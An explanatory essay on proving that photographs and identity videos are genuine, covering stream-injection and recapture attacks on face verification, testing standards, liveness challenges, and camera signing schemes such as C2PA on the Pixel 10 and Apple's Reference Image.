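An impostor can hold a photograph, mask or screen in front of the camera, known as a presentation attack, or bypass the camera through stream injection. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers how to test defences against stream injection. iTeh's catalogue entry *Biometric data injection attack detection* reproduces the specification's opening pages.

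Software can inject a false stream by presenting itself as a camera, because existing operating systems cannot verify that a stream comes from a real one, as *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains. An encrypted connection to the bank doesn't help, because the false stream enters before encryption. Presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, but an attacker can repeat a successful injection in volume, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

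*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, covers US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. In the relevant volume, SP 800-63A-4, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires providers to use technical controls that increase confidence that the media comes from a genuine sensor, such as checks for software posing as a camera. Providers must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery and send data only over authenticated, protected channels. They must also test their automated image analysis on both forged and genuine media, and disclose the share of forgeries it missed to any organization that relies on them and asks for it. If an employee of the provider attends the video session, the provider must add random cues, such as asking the applicant to move.

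NIST recommends, but does not require, authenticating the sensor or having the device attest to its state, measures that could tie a stream to particular hardware. Most of the measures it does require are checks for signs of forgery. Biometric Update reports that European experts consider attestation in camera firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. NIST also requires that presentation attacks succeed less than 7% of the time, but it sets no such limit for injected media. It concedes that live capture and presentation attack detection are "not sufficient to address all possible cases".

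The European specification tells laboratories how to test a product. It distinguishes attack methods, which are ways of getting false data into the system, from attack instruments, which are the false data itself. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, describes three levels. The lowest requires only a statement that the product meets minimum technical requirements. The middle level requires tests with at least 10 instruments and two methods, and the highest requires at least 15 instruments and three methods. Testers must also measure how often the product rejects legitimate users, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The specification excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, so a product can pass without anyone examining the hardware that protects its keys. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the edition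 from the Swedish standards institute SIS, keeps that exclusion.

An international standard based on the European one is still a working draft, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date.

How a laboratory selects attack instruments also limits what these tests can show. Suppose a laboratory drew 15 instruments at random from everything impostors use, and a product blocked them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 18% of impostors' instruments could still get through. No laboratory can draw at random from what impostors will use next year. The same caution applies to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, which reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing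 and wrongly rejected 1.3% of users.

Even attacks in front of the camera defeat many products. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems against presentation attacks, without injection. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 systems that just analysed the image kept missed attacks within the department's limit, as did three of the six that asked the user to do something. Five of the seven products that check identity documents accepted too many fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to reject a real document than a fake.

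### Asking for something the forger could not prepare

A checker can partly take away the adversary's advantage of choosing the input by asking for something unpredictable. The adjuster could phone the homeowner and ask her to film the hole immediately, with a soup ladle beside it. She could not use a video she prepared last week, and the ladle would show that the recording is recent, like the newspaper in a hostage photograph.

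In identity checks, the usual request is a random sequence of movements. If the system draws six movements from ten possible ones, with repeats allowed, a video recorded in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the sequence. An attacker can avoid the mismatch by generating a fake response live, but that takes time. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) relies on both the mismatch and the delay. It checks how closely the eye's response follows a newly randomized visual signal and applies a penalty that rises with the square of any extra delay.

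Real-time face swapping is the difficult case, because the false face follows the impostor's own movements. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested random challenges against it. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36. In the other 72, the researchers used one of two face-swapping programs to give them another person's face, then injected the resulting video. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five, six or nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. The researchers scored the video with an existing detector that had not been trained on either program.

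The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when averaged over the actions. Inverting the formula for the highest possible AUC gives the smallest distance that could produce each score, which rises from 0.51 to 0.85. No single type of action was clearly better than sitting still, so some of the gain probably came from having more footage, as Chakraborty and colleagues would predict.

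One type of challenge, asking people to cover part of the face, lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against one of the programs. Firc and colleagues had run that program with a feature designed to handle objects in front of the face, which may explain the drop, but they did not test the program without it. A challenge that exposed older programs can evidently lose its value, so whoever runs the check has to keep testing challenges against current programs.

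Impostors also took a median of one second longer to complete the actions. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732. The extra second includes the time the computer spent producing and delivering the false face, so a faster attack would probably shorten the delay.

The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks, or 2.8%, and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1%. If those rates held for 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 were impostors, the system would accept some 8,800 applicants, including about three impostors, and reject about 1,100 genuine applicants. The chance that an applicant was an impostor would fall from 1% before the test to 0.03% after a clean result. A clean result would then be very informative, but the evidence for these rates is thin. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group, the researchers tried only two programs, and two misses in 72 are compatible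 with a true rate several times higher.

Checkers can also look beyond the picture. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025) trained classifiers on how a camera responds to the application instead of on what it shows, because software that imitates a camera does not behave quite like camera hardware. The researchers, who work for the verification company Verigram, collected about 32,800 sessions, including 2,812 attacks. Their classifiers reached AUCs above 0.9 on sessions kept out of training. An AUC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55 between genuine and attack sessions, so these attackers left substantial traces outside the picture, however good their false faces were, though attackers who knew of the test might leave fewer.

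The mathematical ceiling applies to whatever the checker measures, and new measurements can raise it. If a fake photograph were statistically identical to a real one, no analysis of its pixels could expose it, but the adjuster could still ask for a live video, call a neighbour or inspect the damage in person.

### What a forgery costs

To reach a distance of zero, a forger has to match genuine recordings in everything the checker measures. Few forgers have the skill or patience to do this, and existing tools can catch many of the fakes in circulation because they are carelessly made. But detection still fails against some forgers, and they are the ones able to put in the most effort.

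The European specification accounts for this by rating attacks on the time, expertise and equipment they take, and on how much the attacker must know about the product. The rating also covers access to the product and to the victim's face or fingerprints. A defence that an expert can beat after months of work may be adequate for a small insurance claim.

Weak detection can also deter people who need to succeed repeatedly. If a detector catches 15% of fakes, a fraudster who submits one forged claim will probably get away with it, but one who submits ten has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm, if the attempts are independent. The insurer must then investigate its alarms, and with a false-positive rate of 5%, only about 3% of them would come from actual fakes.

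Repetition offers no such protection against someone who needs to succeed only once. Firc and colleagues cite an employee who authorized a transfer of 25 million dollars after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. A forger seeking that much money can afford to buy commercial detectors and practise against them before the call.

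## Signing data at the moment of capture

A forger can practise against a detector until a fake passes, but to produce a valid signature, the forger has to obtain the private key or get a device to sign false data with it. How hard it is to get false data signed depends on where in the input pipeline the device signs.

Camera makers sign photographs at different stages. Google's Pixel phones sign a photograph after the camera software has processed it. In September 2026, Apple began selling iPhones whose main camera sensor can sign its own raw output.

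### From a new key to a signed photograph

Most cameras that sign their recordings follow the C2PA standard. Suppose the homeowner's phone is a Pixel 10, which signs every JPEG photograph taken with its built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe the design in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

Before she points the phone at the roof, a separate security chip, the Titan M2, creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key inside. The camera application then asks Google's certificate authority to certify the public key. If the authority accepts the request, it returns a certificate, and the phone is ready to sign.

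When the homeowner presses the shutter button, the sensor sends its readings to the main processor. Before the phone signs anything, firmware and the camera application reconstruct the colours, reduce noise and compress the result into a JPEG file.

The application now hashes the image. The finished file has to include this hash, and a file can't practically contain a hash of itself, so the application skips the bytes that will hold C2PA's data when computing it.

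Next, the application assembles the manifest, the signed bundle that C2PA attaches to a file. It contains a set of assertions, which are individual statements such as "a camera captured this image". One assertion, *a*₁, contains the hash of the image *m*. The application then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document called the claim:

*c* = (*H*(*a*₁), *H*(*a*₂), …, *H*(*a*ₙ))

The security chip signs the claim with the private key *k*, which gives *s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*c*)). This one signature protects everything in the list. If somebody changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in *a*₁. If they correct *a*₁, then *a*₁ no longer matches the claim. If they also correct the claim, the signature check fails.

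Finally, the phone adds a trusted time-stamp. Certificates expire, so a validator checking the recording years later must be able to confirm that the phone signed it while its certificate was still valid. Most C2PA products get the time-stamp from a server. The Pixel 10 can produce its own, using a clock that runs in a secure environment and is separate from the clock Android shows the user. The phone synchronizes this secure clock when online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone has power.

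Dedicated cameras can work in a similar way. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes special firmware for Canon cameras that hashes the pixels and EXIF metadata together and signs the result with a key held in secure hardware. The firmware also includes GPS coordinates and a time from a server in the signed file.

### Assurance levels and device attestation

A certificate is only as reliable as the authority's check on whoever requested it, and any program could send a message over the internet labeled as coming from a camera application.

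C2PA therefore runs a conformance programme that grades signing products by assurance level. Level 1 is the baseline. Level 2, the highest level defined when Lynch and Hanna wrote, requires hard-to-forge evidence that ultimately comes from hardware. The Pixel 10's camera app reached Level 2, and Google said at the time that Android apps were the only mobile apps that could.

As evidence, the phone sends an attestation with its request. This lets Google's authority check that the security chip created the private key, that the phone is genuine, and that it started up in a certified version of Android. The attestation also includes the dates of the latest security patches, the name of the application that asked for the key, and the developer's signing certificate for that application. A forger's program would fail the application check even on a genuine Pixel, and the real application would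 fail the hardware check if someone copied it to a home-made device.

The attestation has to be trustworthy even if someone has tampered with the phone's software. Pixel phones use a technique called the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The chip starts with a built-in secret *u*₀. Before running the first program *p*₁, it combines the secret with the program's hash to make a new one:

*u*₁ = *F*(*u*₀, *H*(*p*₁))

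Nobody can feasibly run the function *F* backwards. The first program receives only *u*₁, and it derives *u*₂ from the hash of the second program in the same way. Replacing any program in the chain changes every later secret and the keys the phone derives from those secrets, so the altered phone can't impersonate an unaltered one.

Even at Level 2, the authority's check can come well before the photograph, because a phone that can sign without a connection must already hold certified keys. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the application and the operating system, and on both being fully patched. They say Google is working with C2PA on levels that would build protection deeper into hardware.

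A larger gap is that the signature doesn't prove where the pixels came from. The security chip signs whatever claim the camera application gives it, and the application hashes whatever image the rest of the phone delivers. Even a camera that no attacker has compromised can sign the wrong picture, as Nikon found in 2025.

### Apple's signed negative

Apple (2026) explains on its security blog the problem that led to Reference Image. Signing the sensor's raw numbers would protect them from the start, but people can't tell what the numbers depict by looking at them. People can look at a signed finished picture, but false data may have entered before it was signed. Apple's solution is for the phone to create a signed "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a picture.

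*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. Gregory has worked on trustworthy cameras for over a decade at the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

When the photographer turns on Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot modify the pixels. The sensor doesn't reconstruct colours, adjust tones or compress anything. It signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the data leaves the sensor. Someone who takes over the operating system can still delete the data, but can't change it without invalidating the signature. False data injected between the sensor and the processor would have no valid signature.

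Some facts about the picture, such as the focal length and digital zoom limits, come from outside the sensor, and the iPhone's Secure Enclave signs them separately. This metadata can't alter the pixels, but somebody could try to combine the pixels from one phone with the metadata from another, so Apple keeps a factory record of which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave.

The negative stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple's own staff can't see the data being processed. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is approved. They then carry out the processing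 that the sensor skipped and produce a JPEG. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the processing software to verify that it doesn't alter the negative during development.

Apple's signing service signs the result with the same signature that appears on every reference image. The signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. A large quantum computer could break RSA. Researchers expect the mathematics behind ML-DSA to withstand one, but they have studied it for much less time. Using both protects the signature if either one fails, which matters for a photograph that a court may want to check in thirty years.

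The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which she can edit freely, and a reference image of the same moment. Once she has developed the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless she restores it. Someone who expects a serious dispute might want to keep the negative, since it is the only copy with the sensor's signature on unprocessed pixels.

### A time before and a time after

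Ordinary time-stamps establish only the latest time a picture could have been taken, but Apple's system also establishes the earliest. On average, an iPhone fetches a time token from Apple's servers roughly every 15 minutes and keeps the most recent one. The token is a small piece of signed data containing the time. In Gregory's account, the sensor signs this token together with the pixels. Nobody could have known the token's signature before Apple issued it, so the sensor must have signed the picture afterwards. The token serves the same purpose as the newspaper in a hostage photograph, but checking it doesn't require anyone to judge what the picture shows.

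After the capture, the phone requests a second token. If *L* is the time on the first token and *U* the time on the second, the capture time *t* satisfies

*L* ≤ *t* ≤ *U*

If tokens arrived exactly every 15 minutes, a photograph taken at a random moment would come an average of seven and a half minutes after *L*. With a good connection, *U* would follow soon after the capture. A phone without a connection can get the second token later, so the interval may be two days long for a photographer who spends two days in the mountains.

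A dishonest owner can exploit this, but only by making the interval wider. Suppose a builder is coming on Monday afternoon to fix an old hole in the homeowner's roof. She photographs the hole that morning, keeps the phone offline through Tuesday night's storm, and reconnects on Wednesday. Both bounds are correct, and the storm falls between them. An adjuster who looks only at the second bound would think the picture could show storm damage, but one who requires the first bound to be later than the storm would reject it.

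The Pixel 10's secure clock gives a single time even when the phone is offline, which is more useful than Apple's interval if the clock is right. But the adjuster then has to trust a clock inside the homeowner's phone. Apple's interval depends on its servers' clocks and the sensor's signature, so tampering with the phone's clock would not change it.

### Withdrawing trust in an image or a sensor

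No design can rule out that somebody will eventually extract a sensor's key or get a false image signed another way. Apple planned for this by making it possible to revoke one image or every image from one sensor. TechSpot reports that the servers give each reference image a confidence score based on whether it has the characteristics Apple expects of its camera hardware. According to Gregory, the score comes from an AI model that Apple keeps private so that forgers can't practise against it. If the pictures from one camera drift too far from what its sensor should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all.

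This is artifact-based detection, but Apple has advantages that the insurer lacks. It inspects raw numbers before compression has damaged the traces, it knows exactly which sensors it made, and it can combine evidence from many pictures by the same sensor. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that weak evidence can accumulate quickly across many samples. If a forger makes only one image with a stolen key, Apple has much less evidence.

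Revoking a whole sensor also makes false alarms serious. If ten million people used the mode and the test wrongly failed one sensor in a million, ten honest photographers, possibly including a war photographer, would each lose every reference image they had taken. A reader of Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, worries that somebody could do this deliberately by compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple invalidates all the journalist's evidence. Apple could revoke individual images instead, but it would have to tell fake images from genuine ones, and the photographer would depend on its judgement.

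### Signing Right Away

Apple's approach requires a custom sensor and a large private cloud. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes a design that other manufacturers could build from parts already found in many phones. The design protects the pixels on their way from the sensor to the processor, processes them in a protected part of that processor, and produces an ordinary C2PA file.

In most phones and cameras, the connection between the sensor and the processor has neither encryption nor any check on who is sending. Jang's design begins with a cryptographic handshake in which each side proves that it is a genuine component. They then share a secret key *q*, and the sensor encrypts each frame *x*ᵢ and attaches a tag

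*g*ᵢ = MAC(*q*, *i*, *x*ᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. Changing any part of the frame makes the tag invalid. The calculation also includes the frame's number *i*, so an attacker can't record a valid frame and send it again later.

The phone needs to produce a signature that outsiders can check, and the tag can't serve as one. The processor needs *q* to check the tag, and anything that holds *q* can also make tags, so a valid tag would prove nothing to the adjuster. In Jang's design, the signing happens in a trusted execution environment, an area of the main processor that the ordinary operating system can't reach. Code there checks and decrypts the frames, converts them into a viewable image, creates the manifest, and signs it with a private key that never leaves that area. Storing the key there also addresses a weakness that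 the software company ElcomSoft exploited in 2010 and 2011, when it extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. The manifest can contain evidence of the whole process, including an attestation of which firmware ran in the protected area.

The proposal builds on ideas that parts of the industry already use. The MIPI Alliance, which sets standards for connections inside mobile devices, has published a camera security framework that authenticates the link between camera and processor and can also encrypt it. The framework is mainly for cars, whose computers must be able to rely on their cameras. Jang points out that it lets a processor verify its input but doesn't let anyone outside the device verify what the processor produces. Jang also cites Truepic, a company that demonstrated a similar system on phones with Qualcomm chips.

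So far, Jang has built a prototype that tests only the authentication of the link, using a small camera, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi. Computing the tag for one 1920 by 1232 pixel frame took about ten million clock cycles. Video at 30 frames a second would need about 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could manage on that chip. Jang concluded that video needs dedicated encryption hardware, which modern phone processors have. The prototype did not include the trusted execution environment. At a later stage, Jang plans to take on the harder task of running a modern camera's image processing safely inside one.

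The proposal differs most from Apple's in where it performs that task. An attacker who owns the phone can study its protected area for as long as they like, and the more image-processing code runs there, the more mistakes they can find. Apple does this work on its own servers instead, where breaking into the phone doesn't help, but this means nobody can finish a reference image without Apple.

### Comparing the designs

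| Design | Where the signature is made | What the viewer must trust | What happens to edits | What the file reveals about the photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 | In the security chip, after the application has processed the image | The sensor's connection, firmware, operating system, application, security chip and Google's certificate authority | Editing software adds a signed entry to the file's history | The signing keys don't link one image to another |
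| Starling Lab's Canon firmware | In the camera, after processing | The firmware, the key's hardware, and the sources of time and location | Later steps add to the file's history | Time and GPS coordinates |
| Apple Reference Image | In the sensor for pixels, in the Secure Enclave for other metadata, and in Apple's cloud for the finished picture | The sensor, Apple's factory records, time service, cloud software and signing service | The reference image stays fixed, and viewers compare it with the edited photo | No public link to a device after development |
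| Signing Right Away (proposal) | In a protected area of the main processor | The sensor, the code in the protected area, and the manufacturer's certificates | As in other C2PA files | A device key that can link images to each other and to a registered owner |

The designs handle edits differently. Suppose the homeowner crops the photograph to remove a neighbour's window. With a Pixel, she can use Google Photos, which checks the existing C2PA data and attaches a new manifest describing the edit. The adjuster can see that somebody cropped the picture, but has to trust the editing software to describe the edit correctly.

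With a reference image, the adjuster doesn't need to trust any editing software, because he can compare the two pictures and see that the window appears in only one. This method is simple and hard to fool, but the homeowner can't use it to prove that a cropped picture is honest without also showing what she removed.

A cryptographic method avoids both problems. In *PhotoProof* (2016), each permitted edit to a signed image produces a short mathematical proof that the new image came from a signed original through permitted edits alone. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the original, such as what was cropped out. The researchers built a working prototype, but neither the Pixel's system nor Apple's uses this method.

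### What a signature gives away

A signature that proves which camera took a picture can also endanger the photographer. If the same key signs her holiday pictures and her anonymous pictures of a police beating, anyone who compares the public keys can link the two sets. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes C2PA as a standard that carries detailed, shareable data about media and the people who create it.

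Google signs each Pixel photograph with a different key, so no one can link photographs by comparing their public keys. The attestation shows that the phone and application are genuine but does not identify the user. Lynch and Hanna say Google's certificate authority keeps no logs of IP addresses or other information that could connect a certificate to a person. They conclude that not even Google can link a user's images.

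Apple gives every reference image the same public signature, which has a similar effect. But its revocation service must keep a private record of which sensor took each image so that it can revoke all the images from one sensor. The record contains no picture data. Phones check images against revocation lists stored on the phone, so nobody else learns which picture a viewer is checking.

Schneier writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but one of his readers points out that Apple says outsiders cannot do this. Apple's service evidently can link the images, because sensor-wide revocation depends on it. Photographers have strong protection from the public, but less from a government that could compel Apple to disclose its records.

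Google's design avoids such a record, but if nobody can tell which images came from the same Pixel, nobody can revoke all the images from a compromised Pixel without also revoking other people's images. Apple can revoke images more precisely because it keeps more information.

Photographers can also reveal themselves by sending the wrong file. Another of Schneier's readers quotes Apple's warning that a Reference mode photo may include the phone's serial number if it is shared before being developed. The undeveloped file may also include the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in. A whistleblower who sends that file could identify the phone to everyone who receives it.

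### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple argues that industry systems based on C2PA add provenance data too late, after false pixels could have entered the file. It also argues that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the result in a way the viewer can't detect. It says timestamps from the phone's operating system are inadequate, and that tying a picture to a public identity can endanger photographers. Apple believes no other commercial system meets its requirements.

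The criticism of late signing is sound, and Jang makes it too, calling a C2PA tool that runs only in software "garbage in, gospel out". It applies to where today's cameras sign, not to C2PA's file format, since Jang's own design would protect the pixels from the sensor onwards and still produce a C2PA file. One of Schneier's readers asks why Apple didn't do the same, given the benefits of an open standard. Apple could apparently have put its common signature in a C2PA manifest without exposing anyone's identity, and people could then have checked reference images with tools they already had.

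Apple's points about time and privacy apply to some C2PA products but not to the Pixel 10, which has a secure clock and uses a new key for every image. Apple is right that an untrustworthy program in an editing chain can misdescribe its edits, but Apple's alternative is to certify no edits at all. If a newspaper publishes a brightened and cropped version of a reference image, Apple's signature doesn't cover that version, and readers benefit from the signature only if the newspaper also publishes the reference image.

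They would then need software to check it. Apple (2026) has announced tools that let other companies' applications display reference images on iOS, iPadOS and macOS. An adjuster with a Windows computer would need other software. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* raised the concern that Apple's system might not work with anyone else's. C2PA has a practical advantage here, since any manufacturer can produce files that every C2PA validator can read.

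The other main objection is that the system depends on one company. Apple makes the sensor, certifies its key, supplies the time, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to revoke it. One of Schneier's readers wrote that Apple will vouch for the image "after you upload it to their servers". InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also questioned the anonymity guarantee because it depends on Apple's cloud.

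Independent checks on that cloud help only partly. Outsiders can inspect the software, and an auditor examined Apple's controls over the system that provisions the servers, according to Apple's report (2026). But the audit covered the year to 30 April 2026, before Reference Image existed as a product. If Apple closed the service, people could still check the signatures on finished reference images, but nobody could develop the negatives left on their phones.

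Pixel owners rely heavily on one company too. Google makes the phone, the operating system and the camera application, and runs the authority that certifies the keys. But other manufacturers and certificate authorities can join C2PA's system, so a newsroom that distrusts Google can buy a camera from someone else and keep the same validator.

Gregory, who helped write C2PA's guiding principles, still considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. That seems right as far as linking the pixels to a physical sensor. But he and the developers InfoQ cites think the sensor's signature isn't enough to prove that a photo shows reality, since a genuine sensor can photograph a screen. Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for this.

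### Who can use it, and what California will require

Very few people can take a reference image so far. The owner has to turn the feature on, and it works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September 2026. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. People in the European Union could develop and view reference images at launch, but not capture them.

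C2PA signing is available more widely. Leica, Sony, Canon and Nikon have sold cameras that support it, and the Pixel 10 signs photos automatically. Automatic signing may matter more in practice than the strength of the signature. A homeowner who photographs her roof in a hurry won't think to turn on a special mode, and the insurer won't be able to tell honest customers who forgot from dishonest ones who chose not to.

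AB 853, a 2025 California law, requires companies that make phones, cameras and voice recorders for sale in the state to offer users a hidden provenance disclosure in each recording. The requirement covers devices they first produce for sale there from 1 January 2028. Devices must add the disclosure by default, and it must include the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The law doesn't require the owner's name.

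AB 853 also addresses the loss of provenance data after publication. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for it in what people post and tell users when it is available. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip it. Companies that break the law face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

Both sets of duties refer to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate. Reference Image, as Apple launched it, would fit poorly because it belongs to one company and is off by default. But the law requires only a disclosure from manufacturers, not proof that a sensor captured the pixels. A phone could comply by letting its camera app sign whatever image the operating system supplied.

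## When a trusted camera records a staged scene

A camera that signs its own sensor data, as the iPhone 18 Pro does in Reference mode, protects a photograph from the moment light reaches the sensor, but it can't control where the light comes from. If the homeowner displays a fake picture of a ruined roof on her television and photographs the screen, the sensor measures the light correctly, the private key stays in the hardware, and the signature matches the pixels. A validator that reports a valid signature is therefore working properly, even though the scene is false.

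Apple guarantees that an iPhone's sensor captured the reference image within a stated period. A photograph of a television satisfies that guarantee. Signing earlier wouldn't help, because there is no data to sign before the sensor produces it.

Recapture is older than signed cameras. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) describes its long use against face-recognition systems, where it is one of the presentation attacks that banks now test for. Forgers who wanted to deceive human viewers had little reason to use it, since they could just post the fake file. Signed cameras give them a reason, because a recaptured fake comes with a genuine signature.

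### Whether viewers notice

Liu and colleagues call a recapture misleading when viewers can't see that the picture contains a screen or print, so a photograph that shows a television's frame doesn't count. A misleading recapture can be innocent. Someone watching an important event on a large television might photograph the screen up close without meaning to suggest they were there. The screen may also fill only part of the picture, as when a person stands in front of a display showing a foreign city. The signed photograph would then seem to prove that they had visited.

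To test whether people notice, the researchers showed 43 adults 16 photographs, eight of real scenes and eight of a television screen. The participants were right 50.15% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. They labelled 44% of the recaptures as recaptures, and about the same share of the originals. (The paper prints their false-alarm rate as 56.1%, but that fits the overall score only if it is the share of originals they accepted.)

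The participants had read a definition of recapture and knew that some of the photographs were recaptures, so an adjuster with a queue of claims and no such warning would probably do no better, though a trained examiner might. The participants were students at one university, with an average age of 24, who viewed the pictures on a 14-inch laptop. The test also used only good televisions, so it doesn't show how well people recognize prints or projections.

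### Measured depth and apparent depth

Most recapture detectors look for traces of a screen, such as moiré, the ripples that appear when a camera photographs a screen's pixel grid. Liu and colleagues object that most of these detectors depend on having information in advance about the display and the camera, both of which the forger chooses.

The system Scoop adds a depth map to a photograph's signed data. The map comes from a time-of-flight sensor, found on some phones, which measures the distance to each part of the scene by emitting light and detecting its return. If someone photographs a street on a television, the map shows a flat surface where the picture shows a road running into the distance.

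A flat surface alone doesn't prove that a scene is staged, since walls and floors are flat too, so Scoop also has to estimate how much depth the picture appears to have. It does this with a neural network that infers distances from a single ordinary image. These networks can be fooled by a flat image, as people can. When the researchers photographed a television with its frame visible, the networks estimated a flat surface, but with the frame out of view, every network they tried estimated the depth of the scene on the screen. Scoop uses this error to find suspicious surfaces. It divides the measured depth map into separate surfaces, compares each one with the network's estimate, and highlights any that appear to have depth the sensor did not find.

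The design allows some editing, as long as editing software can only remove depth data. If the homeowner crops the photograph, the software crops the depth map to match. If she pastes in an object, the software erases the depth readings underneath it, which leaves a flat patch that Scoop can detect.

Liu and colleagues tested Scoop on 78 recapture scenarios and 44 ordinary scenes, using an iPhone 14 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. Scoop caught about 95% of the recaptures on the iPhone and 74% on the Samsung. Liu and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they are detection rates and don't count false alarms. The table adds the false alarm rates and applies both kinds of rate to 10,000 photographs, 100 of them recaptures.

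| Phone | Recaptures caught | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.8% | about 2.2% | 30% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, with a coarser depth map | 90.9% | 17.8% | 5% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.0% | 17.8% | 4% |

The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, which can't be right because even one mistake in about 45 ordinary scenes is 2.2%. The intended figure is probably the fraction 0.02, or 2%. With so few scenes, one mistake is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%.

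The Samsung did worst in complex scenes and near reflective surfaces. Its type of depth sensor is more prone to errors from light bouncing around a room, and the researchers had to align the sensor with the camera themselves. But the middle row shows that depth map quality matters a great deal even on the better phone. With the coarser map, Scoop still caught nine in ten recaptures but raised eight times as many false alarms.

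Scoop highlights suspicious regions and leaves the judgement to the viewer, which seems right given these rates and the number of innocent recaptures. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether viewers use the highlights well. Analysing an iPhone photograph took 69 seconds on average, even with a powerful graphics card, so they suggest that a server could run the analysis once and attach the result.

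The adjuster would face other limits. The phones' depth sensors reach about eight metres, so an honest photograph taken from the far end of the garden may have no useful depth data. Scoop also can't distinguish a flat object from a picture of one, so it can't check documents, such as a contract that someone altered on a screen and then photographed, and it is weaker for close-ups of roof tiles. A solid model with the right shape would match the picture's apparent depth, and the researchers don't claim that Scoop would catch one.

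### Attacks on the checks

*Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on checks that examine only the image. The researchers assumed that a defender would run every signed photograph through two detectors, one for recaptures and one for AI-generated content, so a forger would have to fool both with the same picture. Three recapture detectors caught between 81% and 96% of fakes that the researchers had simply displayed and photographed, but between 5% and 47% of fakes prepared with the attack.

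Photographing a screen also hid some of the evidence that the picture on it was fake. FatFormer, the better of the two deepfake detectors, caught 96% of the original fakes, 72% after an ordinary recapture and 66% after the attack. A forger who recaptures a fake to get a signature may therefore also weaken the traces described earlier.

Using both kinds of detector still helped considerably. Fewer than 1% of ordinary recaptured fakes got past both, and the attack raised that to about 14% at most. But a forger who could run the same detectors at home would need about seven attempts for each success. The test also used fakes from an older family of generators, which FatFormer recognized far more reliably than most detectors recognize the output of the latest commercial ones. A newer generator would probably improve the forger's odds.

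Park and colleagues retrained a recapture detector on images from their attack. The detector then resisted the attack on the display used in training, but not on a different display. They expected depth sensing to be a better defence, because a recaptured picture is flat however carefully someone has prepared it.

In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) defeated state-of-the-art checks that rely on infrared depth sensors, the kind phones use for time-of-flight measurements. They demonstrated the attack on portraits and extended it to video. One version got past both depth-based and image-only detectors. The depth-based checks are vulnerable because the picture and the depth map come from separate sensors. Comparing them is reliable only if both sensors observe the same scene, and an attacker can prevent that.

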